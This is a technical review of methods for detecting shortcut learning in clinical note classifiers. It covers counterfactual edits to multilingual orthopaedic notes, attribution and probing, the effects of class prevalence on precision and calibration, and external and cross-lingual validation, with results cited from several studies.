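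| Patient's sex | Ortho clinic 2. Man, 58. Left hip pain for 5 days. No back pain. | Hip | Hip | Hip |
| Header | Ortho clinic 5. Woman, 58. Left hip pain for 5 days. No back pain. | Hip | **Spinal** | Hip |
| Negation | Ortho clinic 2. Woman, 58. No left hip pain. Back pain for 5 days. | Spinal | **Hip** | **Hip** |
| Whose symptom | Ortho clinic 2. Woman, 58. Mother has left hip pain for 5 days. No back pain. | Unknown | **Hip** | **Hip** |

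Both models label the original note correctly, and the sex edit reveals no flaw in either. The header edit reveals a flaw only in the model that relies on the header. The negation edit reveals a flaw in both, and any classifier that ignores word order would also fail on it.

The last edit shows why physicians have to confirm the labels. The edited note records no complaint of the patient's own, so "unknown" seems right, but the hospital's physicians might disagree. Replacing "hip" with "knee" would make the right label even less clear, since a painful knee could be musculoskeletal, bone or "other".

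A model might also fail the last edit because the word "mother" is rare in orthopaedic notes. To check this, the tester can add "Mother came with her" to the original note. The correct label is still "hip", so if the prediction changes here too, the problem may be the unfamiliar word rather than confusion about whose hip hurts.

### Writing and checking edits in Hindi and Punjabi

A native speaker who knows how local doctors write should make the edits, and a physician who reads the language should check the labels. One person can do both jobs only if a second physician repeats the labelling. K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) recruited six native-speaking software developers for the Hindi tests of sentiment and sentence inference in *Multilingual CheckList*. That is a reasonable choice for text such as film reviews, but a developer cannot decide whether an edited complaint still belongs under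 the label "hip".

Edits that work in English can break the grammar of another language. In Hindi, "she had fallen" is गिर गई थी and "he had fallen" is गिर गया था, so changing the patient's sex also changes the verb. If the tester swaps only the word for "woman", the sentence becomes ungrammatical, and a changed prediction may be due to the error. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) reports that CheckList cannot keep such forms in agreement, and that templates translated from English cause problems with them too.

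Machine translation causes further problems. K and colleagues found that translating a template word for word did not work well because word order and syntax differ between languages. Swapping one word in a translated sentence did not work well either. If the tester translates the original and edited English notes separately, the translations may differ in more than the edited detail. For example, "back" may become पीठ (the back) in one note and कमर (the lower back or waist) in the other. K and colleagues add that a large set of translated sentences is hard to verify because someone has to read every one.

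Editing real Hindi and Punjabi notes directly avoids most of this. The orthopaedic notes that Ali and colleagues describe mix scripts, so changing the script would be a realistic edit.

Automatic checks can reduce the physicians' work but not replace it. Programs often check whether two sentences mean the same thing by comparing their vectors, but "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have very similar vectors. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used a stricter filter for English medical questions. A rewording passed if at least two of three inference models classified the original and the rewording as each following from the other.

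Of 2,000 machine-written rewordings, 1,776 passed the filter. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these, and the clinician rejected only 15, leaving a final set of 1,761. The filter therefore let through few bad rewordings, but some of the 224 it removed may have been good. A filter built for English may not work as well on Punjabi.

The tester should compare the tokens before and after each edit. If someone misspells दर्द ("pain") as दरद, accent stripping removes the difference, so DistilBERT's prediction cannot change and the test doesn't measure the model's robustness. In Punjabi, if the vocabulary lacks Gurmukhi letters, replacing the word for "lower back" with the word for "hip" may leave the tokens unchanged, and the model then cannot pass a test that requires its prediction to change.

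### Comparing each edit with a neutral one

A prediction may change after an edit because the model is unstable. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, a prompted language model, 919 questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven answers, far too few to show that gender matters more than wording.

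The neutral edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. With another prompted model, Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues found that paraphrases changing 5% of the tokens altered 5% or 6% of the answers to two triage questions, while paraphrases changing 60% altered 13% or 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite would therefore make the one-word edit seem harmless.

Counting changed labels also misses smaller effects. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-32B had to decide whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But a change from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The model's probabilities were usually far enough from 50% that this shift did not change its answer. Testers should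 therefore record the probabilities as well as the labels before and after each edit.

The labels that predictions change to are also informative. Suppose replacing the hip clinic's header with the spinal clinic's changes 40 of 300 predictions, while replacing one date with another changes 12. If 35 of the 40 become "spinal", the model is very probably using the header, because general instability would more likely scatter the new predictions over several labels.

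A model may still use an attribute even when editing it has no more effect than a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical test and found that only 5 of 120 comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline, none of them involving gender. But that test had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the clinical meaning, which would raise the baseline.

### Results for fine-tuned encoders

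Fine-tuned encoders with nearly the same score can respond very differently to edits. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) tested BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT, three BERT-based models with different pretraining, each fine-tuned on the same American admission notes to predict discharge diagnoses and death in hospital. Their AUROCs for death were 0.826, 0.840 and 0.843, respectively. The researchers changed the age, gender or ethnicity in the 9,829 test notes and averaged each model's predictions.

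CORe's predicted risk of death depended strongly on the patient's age. PubMedBERT's rose only a little after 60 and more steeply after 90, while BioBERT's hardly changed below 90. Old age is a sound reason to predict a higher risk, so a model that ignores age is leaving out relevant information. On the diagnosis task, the models assigned 73-year-olds a higher risk of irregular heartbeat than 74-year-olds, which suggests that they had learned each age as a separate word instead of as a number.

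Gender had a much smaller effect on predicted deaths. PubMedBERT's average predicted risk was 0.335 for notes edited to describe women, 0.333 for men and 0.326 for transgender patients. The training data contained only seven transgender patients, so the model had almost no examples from which to learn a clinical difference.

These averages can hide shifts in individual notes. An edit that raises the predicted risk by 0.1 in half the notes and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half leaves the average unchanged. Van Aken and colleagues measured how predictions moved but not whether they were correct, and did not compare the shifts with those from a neutral edit. The age results are still good evidence that AUROC does not show which features a clinical encoder uses.

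The contest run by Jullien and colleagues did measure correct responses to edits. Each model read part of a trial report and had to decide whether a statement followed from it or contradicted it. The F1 scores are for the original statements, and the other two scores are for edited versions:

| System | How it was adapted | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
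| DeBERTa, first team | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, second team | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted, no fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The two DeBERTa systems and GPT-4 scored within 0.01 of one another on the original statements, but their faithfulness ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. Most of the label-changing edits turned a true statement into a contradiction, so a model that tended to answer "contradiction" whenever the wording looked odd would get a high faithfulness score. It would also have a lower consistency score, so the two scores have to be read together. Even GPT-4 changed its answer after 22% of the edits that should have made no difference.

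Negation is especially important to test in small encoders. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that they still represent it poorly, although further training on varied examples from a large language model helped a great deal. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that models that match chest X-rays with text failed systematically on negation and could confuse "pleural effusion" with "no pleural effusion". Neither study concerns orthopaedic labels, but an encoder with this weakness would fail the negation edit in the illustration while doing well on notes that rarely mention absent symptoms.

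### Results for prompted language models

Most recent studies edit the input of large language models that answer from a prompt. These models have not learned from the hospital's labels, so any shortcuts probably come from pretraining or from the prompt. The results show which edits are worth trying, but not how a fine-tuned DistilBERT would behave.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested whether mentions of alcohol or smoking lead models to report drug use that the note does not support. They used the MIMIC part of the social history notes in which Ding and colleagues studied confounding by hospital. The table gives the share of notes without recorded drug use that the models wrongly labelled as showing current or past use:

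| Model | Patient drinks | Patient drinks, alcohol mentions deleted | No recorded drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 66.2% | 55.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 26.9% | 12.2% |

The gap between the first and last columns is only a correlation, because people who drink may have notes that differ in other ways. The deletions, which are the actual test, lowered the prompted model's error rate by 11 points, less than a third of the 37-point gap. The rest could come from mentions of smoking, for instance, or from drug histories that are harder to interpret.

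The percentages fit a group of 145 drinkers, so deleting the alcohol mentions removed a net 16 errors in the prompted model and 8 in the fine-tuned one. Eight is a small number, and the researchers do not compare it with the effect of deleting other words. The fine-tuned Llama is the closest of these models to the orthopaedic setting because it learned from labelled notes, although it is not a BERT-type encoder.

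Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, once with "The patient is a male" or similar wording in the prompt and once with the female version. The answer should depend on the evidence in the summary, but it changed with the stated sex in 9.7% of summaries for gout, 35.1% for diabetes and 53.5% for high blood pressure, with an average of 25.1% across all 16 diseases.

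The gender word was in the instruction, and the summary stayed the same. Summaries usually reveal the patient's sex through words such as "she", so one of the two prompts probably contradicted the text. The researchers did not measure how many answers a neutral edit would change. Yang and colleagues found that small paraphrases changed only 5% or 6% of the same model's answers on two other tasks, so instability alone seems unlikely to explain the 53.5%, though it could explain a much larger share of the 9.7%.

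Stronger models have also lost accuracy after label-changing edits. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took 40 medical questions with images and replaced each image with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, and newer models may do better. The test measured how the models use images, not how they read notes.

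A tester could also adapt edits from other stress tests. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), one test has a patient insist that their diabetes is well controlled when the clinical findings indicate otherwise. An orthopaedic version could have a patient blame the hip when the examination points to the spine. *DeVisE* (2025) changes vital signs by different amounts to test whether large language models respond more strongly to more severe changes. The effect was stronger in templated notes than in raw notes, so testing only on tidy artificial notes may overstate how well a model responds.

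### Searching the classifier for suspicious phrases

Edits test only the cues that someone has thought of. BEE, a method from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), uses the trained classifier's weights to list candidate cues. It needs an encoder that gives phrases and whole notes comparable vectors.

The method starts with the vector of each class name as the initial weights for that class, then trains the added layer on labelled notes. During training, the weights move towards whatever helps predict the class. A program next extracts common phrases from the notes, and a language model and a dictionary remove those related to the classes themselves. For each remaining phrase with vector v, and each class k with weights wₖ, BEE calculates:

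score = wₖ · v − the lowest value of w · v for any class

A high score means that the phrase pulls predictions towards class k much more than towards at least one other class. For example, if a phrase's product with the class weights is 0.30 for "no finding" and 0.05 for "finding", its score for "no finding" is 0.25. BEE then keeps the phrases ranked above the point where the scores level off.

Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to the task of classifying chest X-ray notes by whether the radiologist had found a problem. BEE flagged "chest examination" as a cue for "no finding". Notes without a finding often mention the examination to report that it revealed nothing, while notes with a finding name the disease.

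They then added "chest examination" to every note, which should not change any label. Recall rose by 2.1% for notes without a finding and fell by 2.2% for notes with one, so the model missed slightly more disease. The effect is small, and without a neutral phrase for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of it is specific to these words. The researchers also wrote a sentence stating that a chest examination had found signs of disease, and the classifier wrongly labelled it "no finding". One chosen example does not show how often such errors happen.

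This classifier was a single layer on top of an encoder with fixed weights, so the result for radiology notes does not show how a fully fine-tuned clinical encoder behaves. Păduraru and colleagues report that cues found with BEE also affect fully trained networks, but their main evidence comes from images.

A simpler version would work for the orthopaedic encoders. Apart from a constant for each class, w · v is the score the classifier would give a note containing only that phrase. So a tester can run each common phrase through the fine-tuned DistilBERT on its own and list those whose scores strongly favour one class. A physician should remove from the list any phrases that justify the label, and the tester should then add or delete the rest in real notes. Some of the high scores will be false alarms because phrases are much shorter than notes.

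### Word attribution

Word attribution estimates how much each word contributed to one prediction. The simplest method deletes a word and records how far the score falls. Another multiplies the word's input vector by the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes when the vector changes slightly. The gradient can be misleadingly small for an essential word if more evidence would no longer raise the score.

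Integrated gradients reduces this problem by moving gradually from a blank input b to the real input x. It multiplies the total change in each input by the average gradient along the way:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between b and x

S is the model's score for a label, and the attributions add up to S(x) − S(b), the whole change in that score. When the tokeniser has split a Hindi word into letters, the tester adds up the letters' attributions.

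Even an exact attribution can fail to show how the model uses the words. Suppose a note can contain two cues, such as a template heading (x₁) and a typist's abbreviation (x₂), each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Under one rule, the score S is 1 only if both are present (S = x₁x₂). Under another, either is enough (S = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂).

| Rule | Drop in score after deleting one cue | Integrated gradients, each cue |
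|---|---|---|
| Both cues needed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either cue enough | 0 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions whether a model needs both of two cues or either one is enough. Deleting one cue distinguishes these rules, but when either cue is enough, it wrongly suggests that neither matters. The tester has to delete each cue separately and then both together to find the rule.

Attributions also do not show how the model combines words. In "No left hip pain. Back pain for 5 days", a high value for "no" could mean that the model links it to the hip, or that the model uses it as a sign of a doctor who writes "no" often and sees most of the spinal patients. Moving "no" to the back pain, as in the original example, would distinguish the two explanations.

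A highlighted word that makes sense to a clinician is weak evidence that the model understands the text. Yang and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which methods for inspecting networks gave plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A useful check is to repeat the attribution on an encoder that has not learned the task. If the attribution highlights much the same words, the pattern does not come from anything the model learned.

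### Probing, and the difference between stored and used

Probing tests what information an encoder's vectors contain. The tester freezes the encoder, collects a vector for each note, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict something other than the diagnosis, such as the hospital department. If the probe is accurate on new notes, the vectors contain information about the department.

However, the probe itself may have learned the task from details in the vectors. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the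 control task.

For notes, a tester could assign each doctor at random to an invented department and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe is right on 90% of notes for the real departments and 85% for the invented ones, it probably relies on signs of individual doctors in both cases. The selectivity of five points is then little evidence that the vectors represent departments as such. The evidence would be much stronger if accuracy on the invented departments were only 40%. Both tasks need the same number of classes, of similar sizes, and the same doctors must appear in the training and test notes.

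High selectivity does not show that the diagnostic model uses the information. In a classifier with a single added layer and six labels, the probabilities depend only on the differences between the six scores, and five differences determine the rest. A vector of 768 numbers can vary in 768 independent directions, but at most five can affect the probabilities. A probe can read information from any of the other 763 or more, even though they have no effect on the probabilities.

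Suppose one number in the vector records evidence about the hip and another the department. If the added layer multiplies the second number by zero for every label, a probe can identify the department perfectly even though the predicted diagnosis never depends on that number. Pretraining leaves a lot of information in the vectors that a particular task may not need.

If a probe fails to recover the department, the model may still be using it as a shortcut. A simple probe may miss information that a larger one could extract, and the encoder may use a cue in its earlier layers that is hard to recover from the final vector.

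To find out whether the model uses the department to predict a diagnosis, the tester has to change the text that reveals the department. If a probe can identify the hip clinic from the model's vectors for its notes, the tester replaces the clinic's header, abbreviations and date format with those of the spinal clinic and leaves the complaint unchanged. If the predicted diagnoses change no more often than after a neutral edit of the same size, and the probabilities hardly change, the model probably makes little use of these signs of the department, even though its vectors contain them.

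## Testing with other class frequencies, hospitals and languages

Edited notes still come from the hospital that supplied the training data. A tester can also run the model on notes from another hospital, where a template heading or a doctor's style may no longer go with the label. But a new hospital usually has a different mix of patients and a different way of writing notes, and sometimes uses another language. If all of these change at once, the tester cannot tell which one lowered the score. Class frequencies are the easiest to start with, because much of their effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

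### How class frequencies change precision

Suppose a label applies to a share π of N notes, and the model has a recall of t and a false-positive rate of f for that label. It gives the label correctly πtN times and wrongly (1 − π)fN times, so:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 for the label "unknown". If one note in six is "unknown", then 6,000 notes include 1,000 of them. The model finds 850 and wrongly labels 150 of the other 5,000 as "unknown", so its precision is 0.85. In the natural-prevalence orthopaedic set, only 2.42% of the English notes are "unknown", or about 145 in 6,000. The same model finds 123 of them and wrongly labels 176 others, so its precision is 0.41. Its F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.56 solely because the label is rarer. For a label as common as "hip", at 53.9%, the same recall and false-positive rate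 would give a precision of 0.97.

Recall should not change with class frequencies, because it depends only on the notes that have the label. This assumes that each class contains the same kind of notes in both test sets, as it does when one set is made by randomly sampling notes within each class of the other.

The false-positive rate is less stable because it depends on the mix of the other labels. Suppose the model wrongly labels 9% of hip notes "unknown" but 1.5% of the notes in each of the other four classes. If these five classes are equally common, the false-positive rate is 3%. With the natural English frequencies, hip notes make up more than half of the notes in the five classes, so the rate rises to 5.6% and precision falls to 0.27. An accurate forecast therefore requires the full table of true and predicted labels.

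### DistilBERT on the two orthopaedic sets

On the natural-prevalence set, DistilBERT's macro-F1 is much lower than on the controlled set in Hindi and Punjabi, and slightly higher in English. Some of this would happen to any model. The third column below keeps DistilBERT's recall and false-positive rate for each label as they were in the controlled set, and calculates the macro-F1 they would give at the natural frequencies:

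| Language | Controlled set | Controlled results at natural frequencies | Reported on the natural-prevalence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.695 | 0.61 | 0.720 |
| Hindi | 0.810 | 0.70 | 0.669 |
| Punjabi | 0.792 | 0.70 | 0.645 |

The change in class frequencies alone would lower macro-F1 by about 0.1 in every language, which is most of the reported fall in Hindi and Punjabi. The fall is also consistent with Ali and colleagues' explanation in the first preprint that DistilBERT's high scores depended on the benchmark's controlled structure. However, a lower macro-F1 on uneven classes does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

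The two reported scores also come from different models, because Ali and colleagues trained DistilBERT separately on each set. The natural-prevalence set is 7.5 times larger, so the amount of training changed along with the class frequencies.

Recall changed as well as precision. DistilBERT's mean recall fell from 0.84 to 0.63 in Hindi and from 0.78 to 0.63 in Punjabi, but rose from 0.68 to 0.73 in English. Training on uneven classes can explain some of this, because it makes a model less likely to predict rare labels. On Hindi spinal notes, for example, recall fell from 0.86 to 0.65, while the false-positive rate implied by the published precision fell from about 7% to 0.5%.

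But the same training should make the model more likely to choose hip, by far the most common Hindi label. Instead, recall on Hindi hip notes fell from 0.85 to 0.74, although DistilBERT trained on about 17,000 of them instead of 700. More examples of the same kind of note should not make a model worse at recognising it. Giving rare classes extra weight in training could lower this recall, but it would not obviously explain why the AUROC for hip also fell, from 0.93 to 0.75.

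Average macro-F1 fell only for DistilBERT, from 0.765 to 0.678. It rose for the other encoders, most of all for mDeBERTa, from 0.37 to 0.75. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence that DistilBERT is unusually fragile. But average AUROC, which does not depend directly on how common a label is, fell nearly as much for the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa (0.90 to 0.79) as for DistilBERT (0.92 to 0.79).

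In both experiments, the training notes had the same class frequencies as the test notes, so neither shows what happens when the frequencies change after training. The team could test this by running the DistilBERT trained on controlled notes on the natural-prevalence test notes, leaving out any it was trained on. If recall stays the same and precision changes as the formula predicts, class frequencies are the whole explanation. If recall falls, the notes themselves must differ in some way that affects the model's predictions.

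### Calibration

A change in class frequencies also makes a model's probabilities wrong. If the model learned from balanced classes, a tester can correct the probabilities by multiplying each one by that label's new share of the notes, dividing by the label's old share, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose such a model gives an English note a probability of 0.6 for "unknown" and 0.4 for hip. In the natural-prevalence set, "unknown" is about a seventh as common as in the balanced training notes, and hip is more than three times as common. Correcting for these frequencies changes the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.94, and the predicted label to hip. Even a model that understood every note as well as the text allowed would need this correction. Poor calibration after a change in frequencies is therefore weak evidence of shortcut learning.

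In the first preprint, Ali and colleagues describe DistilBERT's calibration as brittle when the data distribution shifts. These are the average calibration errors of all five encoders on the two sets:

| Encoder | Controlled set | Natural-prevalence set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.035 | 0.097 | +0.062 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.003 | 0.096 | +0.093 |
| IndicBERT | 0.003 | 0.082 | +0.079 |
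| mDeBERTa | 0.008 | 0.085 | +0.077 |
| IndicBERT-HPA | 0.112 | 0.077 | −0.035 |

Calibration worsened for all four baselines, least for DistilBERT. If this is a sign of brittleness, the multilingual encoders are brittle too. A mismatch between training and test class frequencies cannot explain the worse calibration either, since each encoder trained on notes with the same class frequencies as its test notes.

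Some of the increase may not be real, because the controlled calibration errors (ECE) for XLM-RoBERTa, IndicBERT and mDeBERTa are suspiciously small, between 0.002 and 0.009 in every language. With 900 test notes per language, even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the number of confidence groups, because accuracy varies by chance.

### The recall of models that nobody retrained

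The three large language models provide a cleaner comparison than the encoders because the team did not train them on either set. They used the same prompt for both sets and deterministic decoding, which means that a model always gives the same answer to the same note. Mean recall should therefore be about the same in both sets, but the gap already seen for DeepSeek in English appears for every model and language:

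| Model | Language | Mean recall, controlled set | Mean recall, natural-prevalence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | English | 0.256 | 0.693 |
| DeepSeek | Hindi | 0.310 | 0.657 |
| DeepSeek | Punjabi | 0.220 | 0.572 |
| Mistral | English | 0.274 | 0.565 |
| Mistral | Hindi | 0.188 | 0.549 |
| Mistral | Punjabi | 0.194 | 0.444 |
| Zephyr | English | 0.192 | 0.611 |
| Zephyr | Hindi | 0.200 | 0.604 |
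| Zephyr | Punjabi | 0.200 | 0.612 |

All nine recalls rose, by between 0.25 and 0.44, which is too much for chance to explain. In English, for example, DeepSeek's recall rose by 0.437, and the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.02, with 150 test notes per label in the controlled set and at least 160 in the other.

Class frequencies cannot explain it either. They can raise accuracy. A program that labels every English note "hip" would go from 16.7% to 53.9%, but its mean recall would be 0.167 in both sets because it would find all the hip notes and none of the others.

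Zephyr's results are the strangest, because it seemed to give the same answer to all the controlled Hindi and Punjabi notes, yet its mean recall on the natural-prevalence notes is about 0.6 in both languages.

In the first preprint, Ali and colleagues suggest that language models "can approximate dominant class patterns under realistic prevalence". But the models classify one note at a time and have no information about which label is most common at the hospital. Even if they had it, favouring that label would not raise recall averaged equally over all six labels.

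There are several possible causes:

- The team may have run the two tests with different prompts, model versions or lists of labels, despite describing one protocol. Zephyr's controlled scores would fit a set with five labels better than one with six.
- The program that extracts the label from each answer may have failed more often in one test. Such a parsing error could lower every score.
- The controlled notes may not be a random sample of each class. If someone selected them in another way, they could be harder.
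- The tables may contain results from the wrong experiment.

A parsing error would affect only the language models, but if the controlled notes are different in kind, changes in the encoders' scores between the two sets can't be attributed to class frequencies either. The team could investigate by comparing the saved answers for notes that appear in both tests. If the answers differ, the procedure changed. If they match, either the two sets contain different kinds of notes or someone made a mistake in calculating or copying the scores.

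### Moving to another hospital

In external validation, the tester freezes the model and all its settings, runs it on another hospital's notes, and compares recall for each label before looking at precision or macro-F1. Physicians should label the new notes by the same rules as the old ones, since a different definition of "musculoskeletal" would look like a model failure.

The tester also needs to know how well any model could do at the new hospital. Suppose a classifier's macro-F1 falls from 0.81 at the original hospital to 0.62 at the new one. If a model trained on the new hospital's notes reaches only 0.65, the score fell mostly because those notes are harder to classify. If it reaches 0.85, the original model depended on something that did not hold at the new hospital.

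Published tests that change only the hospital seem to be scarce outside English. The closest example is *MOSAIC* (Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned language models with 4 to 12 billion weights (MedGemma-4B, Llama-8B and Gemma-12B) to mark which findings, such as an enlarged heart, a chest X-ray report mentions. Some of the test reports came from a hospital in Spain and existed in both Spanish and an English translation, so the researchers could change the source of the reports without changing the language.

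After training on American reports alone, the three models had F1 scores of 84 to 87 out of 100 on other American reports. On the English versions of the Spanish hospital's reports, they scored 74 to 80. The drop was 13 points for MedGemma-4B, 8 for Llama-8B and 4 for Gemma-12B. The table shows what happened when the team added training reports from the Spanish hospital:

| Training reports | Spanish hospital, English version | Spanish hospital, Spanish version |
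|---|---|---|
| American only | 74–80 | 71–76 |
| Plus the Spanish hospital's reports in English | 92–95 | 84–91 |
| Plus the same hospital's reports in Spanish | 93–95 | 92–94 |

In the second row, models trained on the hospital's own reports scored 92 to 95, so the reports were not especially hard, and the original models lacked something specific to that source.

Differences other than how the hospital's doctors write may explain part of the drop. The American data has 14 possible findings and the Spanish data has up to 49. A language model had also extracted sentences about abnormalities from the Spanish reports, leaving texts that averaged 115 characters, compared with 760 for the American reports. Changes in findings, labelling rules and report format could each lower the score even if the original model used no shortcut.

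Scores also rose when French and Danish reports were added to the training data. The three models went from 76–83 to 99 on the French reports and from 63–69 to 82–86 on the Danish ones. These gains show that training on reports from the same source helps, but the source's labelling habits and templates may contribute as much as its clinical language.

A hospital may be able to adapt a model with few labels of its own. Schiavone and colleagues reached a weighted F1 of 82 with 80 annotated Danish reports and data augmentation, compared with 86 with all 1,600 reports. However, fine-tuning on local notes can teach the model local shortcuts, so a good score afterwards does not show that the model has stopped relying on shortcuts.

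### Training in one language and testing in another

Researchers can also test cross-lingual transfer by training a multilingual encoder on labelled notes in one language and testing it on notes in another. If the encoder gives "hip pain" and its Hindi translation similar vectors, a classifier that has learned the English phrase can label the Hindi one. An English template heading or a doctor's favourite English phrase would do little to help the classifier label Hindi notes, so successful transfer rules out some shortcuts.

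Successful transfer between languages does not rule out shortcuts that both languages share. Notes from one hospital may have the same date format, section order, abbreviations or typical length in every language. A heading and its translation may also have similar vectors. Class frequencies can be similar too. Hip is the most common label in both English and Hindi in the natural-prevalence set, so an encoder that learned from the English notes to default to "hip" in uncertain cases would also be right about most of the uncertain Hindi notes. This default would fail in Punjabi, where hip notes are rare. Transfer tests should therefore use balanced sets.

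*MOSAIC* shows how much a shared source can help. When the team added the Spanish hospital's reports in English, scores on the Spanish versions rose by 13 to 15 points, although the models had not yet trained on any labelled Spanish reports. Adding the Spanish text raised scores by only another 3 to 9 points. Much of the original gap in Spanish was therefore due to the source of the reports and its labels rather than the language.

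A high score after transfer can also suggest shortcut learning. DistilBERT, if it is the English version, had almost no Hindi in its pretraining. If it were trained only on the English orthopaedic notes and still did well in Hindi, it would probably be using numbers, note length or Latin-script terms. Repeating the test without those terms would show whether they were responsible. XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on Hindi as well as English, so it could do well without these shortcuts. Comparing the two encoders would therefore be more informative than either score alone.

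### When the labels disagree

Low scores after transfer are also hard to interpret. Raithel, Frei and colleagues (2025), in *Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to find the names of drugs in medical texts. They combined nine datasets in German, English, French and Spanish. These are the F1 scores for transfer to Spanish and French, with partial matches counted as correct:

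| Training language | Tested on Spanish | Tested on French |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| German | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| French | 0.71 | not transfer |
| Spanish | not transfer | 0.59 |

Training on German gave slightly better results in Spanish than training on French, even though French is closer to Spanish, so similarity between languages is not all that matters. Training on English gave the worst results in both columns. The researchers note that they had only one English dataset, so the model may have adapted too closely to one kind of text.

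The French scores were the lowest even when the training data was French, which suggests a problem with the French datasets. In one of them, DEFT, a model trained on all four languages had a precision of only 0.19. Its supposed mistakes included "Rivotril" and "paroxétine", drugs that the annotators had not marked. In other datasets, the label that the researchers treated as medication also covered enzymes, vitamins or body substances. Raithel and colleagues conclude that conflicting annotation rules may have hurt the scores more than the change of language did.

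This is plausible, but the other evidence they cite is mixed. In two earlier English-to-German tests with the same encoder, the F1 was 72% when the annotation rules were identical and 69% when they differed. The tests used different data, so the small gap is inconclusive.

Medication names are also an easy case for transfer. "Paroxetine" is "Paroxetin" in German and "paroxetina" in Spanish, so an encoder can recognise the name from its spelling, without any information about what the drug does. However, Raithel and colleagues found correctly marked drugs that were absent from the training data, which suggests that context also helped. They warn that transfer may be harder between languages with different scripts, such as from English to Hindi or Punjabi.

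### When local documentation causes the failure

*Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (Lanz, Datseris and colleagues, 2026) provides a much harder test, using reports that clinicians had annotated for an international registry. For each question on the registry's form, an encoder has to find the passages that contain the answer or indicate that there are none. About 64% of the questions have no supporting passage, and on these the encoder scores 100 if it selects no passage and 0 otherwise.

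The table gives the F1 scores of mmBERT, the best encoder, after training on the test language and after training only on the other languages. The last column is the score of a program that never finds anything, estimated from the share of questions without a passage in the whole dataset:

| Test language | Trained on this language | Trained on the other languages | Always "no passage" |
|---|---|---|---|
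| Bulgarian | 90.5 | 66.8 | about 66 |
| Greek | 90.1 | 55.2 | about 52 |
| English | 80.7 | 63.5 | about 64 |
| Polish | 81.7 | 66.5 | about 69 |
| Romanian | 80.8 | 63.4 | about 64 |
| Average | 84.8 | 63.1 | about 63 |

Without reports in the test language, the encoder did no better on average than a program that ignores the report. The last column suggests that hardly any of the encoder's ability carried over, although an F1 of 63 alone might suggest that about three quarters did. Transfer scores therefore need to be compared with a simple baseline, as ordinary scores do.

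Lanz and colleagues attribute the encoder's poor results to differences in documentation rather than a failure to understand the reports. Bulgarian reports give cholesterol in mmol/L, while most of the others use mg/dL. Bulgarian doctors also use a different version of the coma scale. English reports give the patient's date of birth but not their age, so an encoder that has learned to rely on a stated age can't use that cue. Dates in Polish reports start with the year, while those in most of the others start with the day.

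These habits rely on valid cues, so they are not shortcuts. A stated age, for example, is the right evidence for a question about age, and a doctor trained in one country might also need a little time to adjust to another country's reports. A model can therefore fail to transfer because valid cues take a different form elsewhere.

Two results support this explanation. Adding real reports from other countries to the training data lowered the average F1 from 84.8 to 80.7. Lanz and colleagues report that adding translations of reports already in the training set did not cause the same problem. But the reports in each language also come from a different set of hospitals, so the effects of language and hospital are not fully separate. The researchers suggest comparing hospitals that use the same language.

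Transfer seems to work much better in the second part of their system, which fills in the form from the passages. With passages chosen by clinicians, the accuracy of the best model, Med42, fell only from 95.1% to 89.4% when it had no training reports in the test language.

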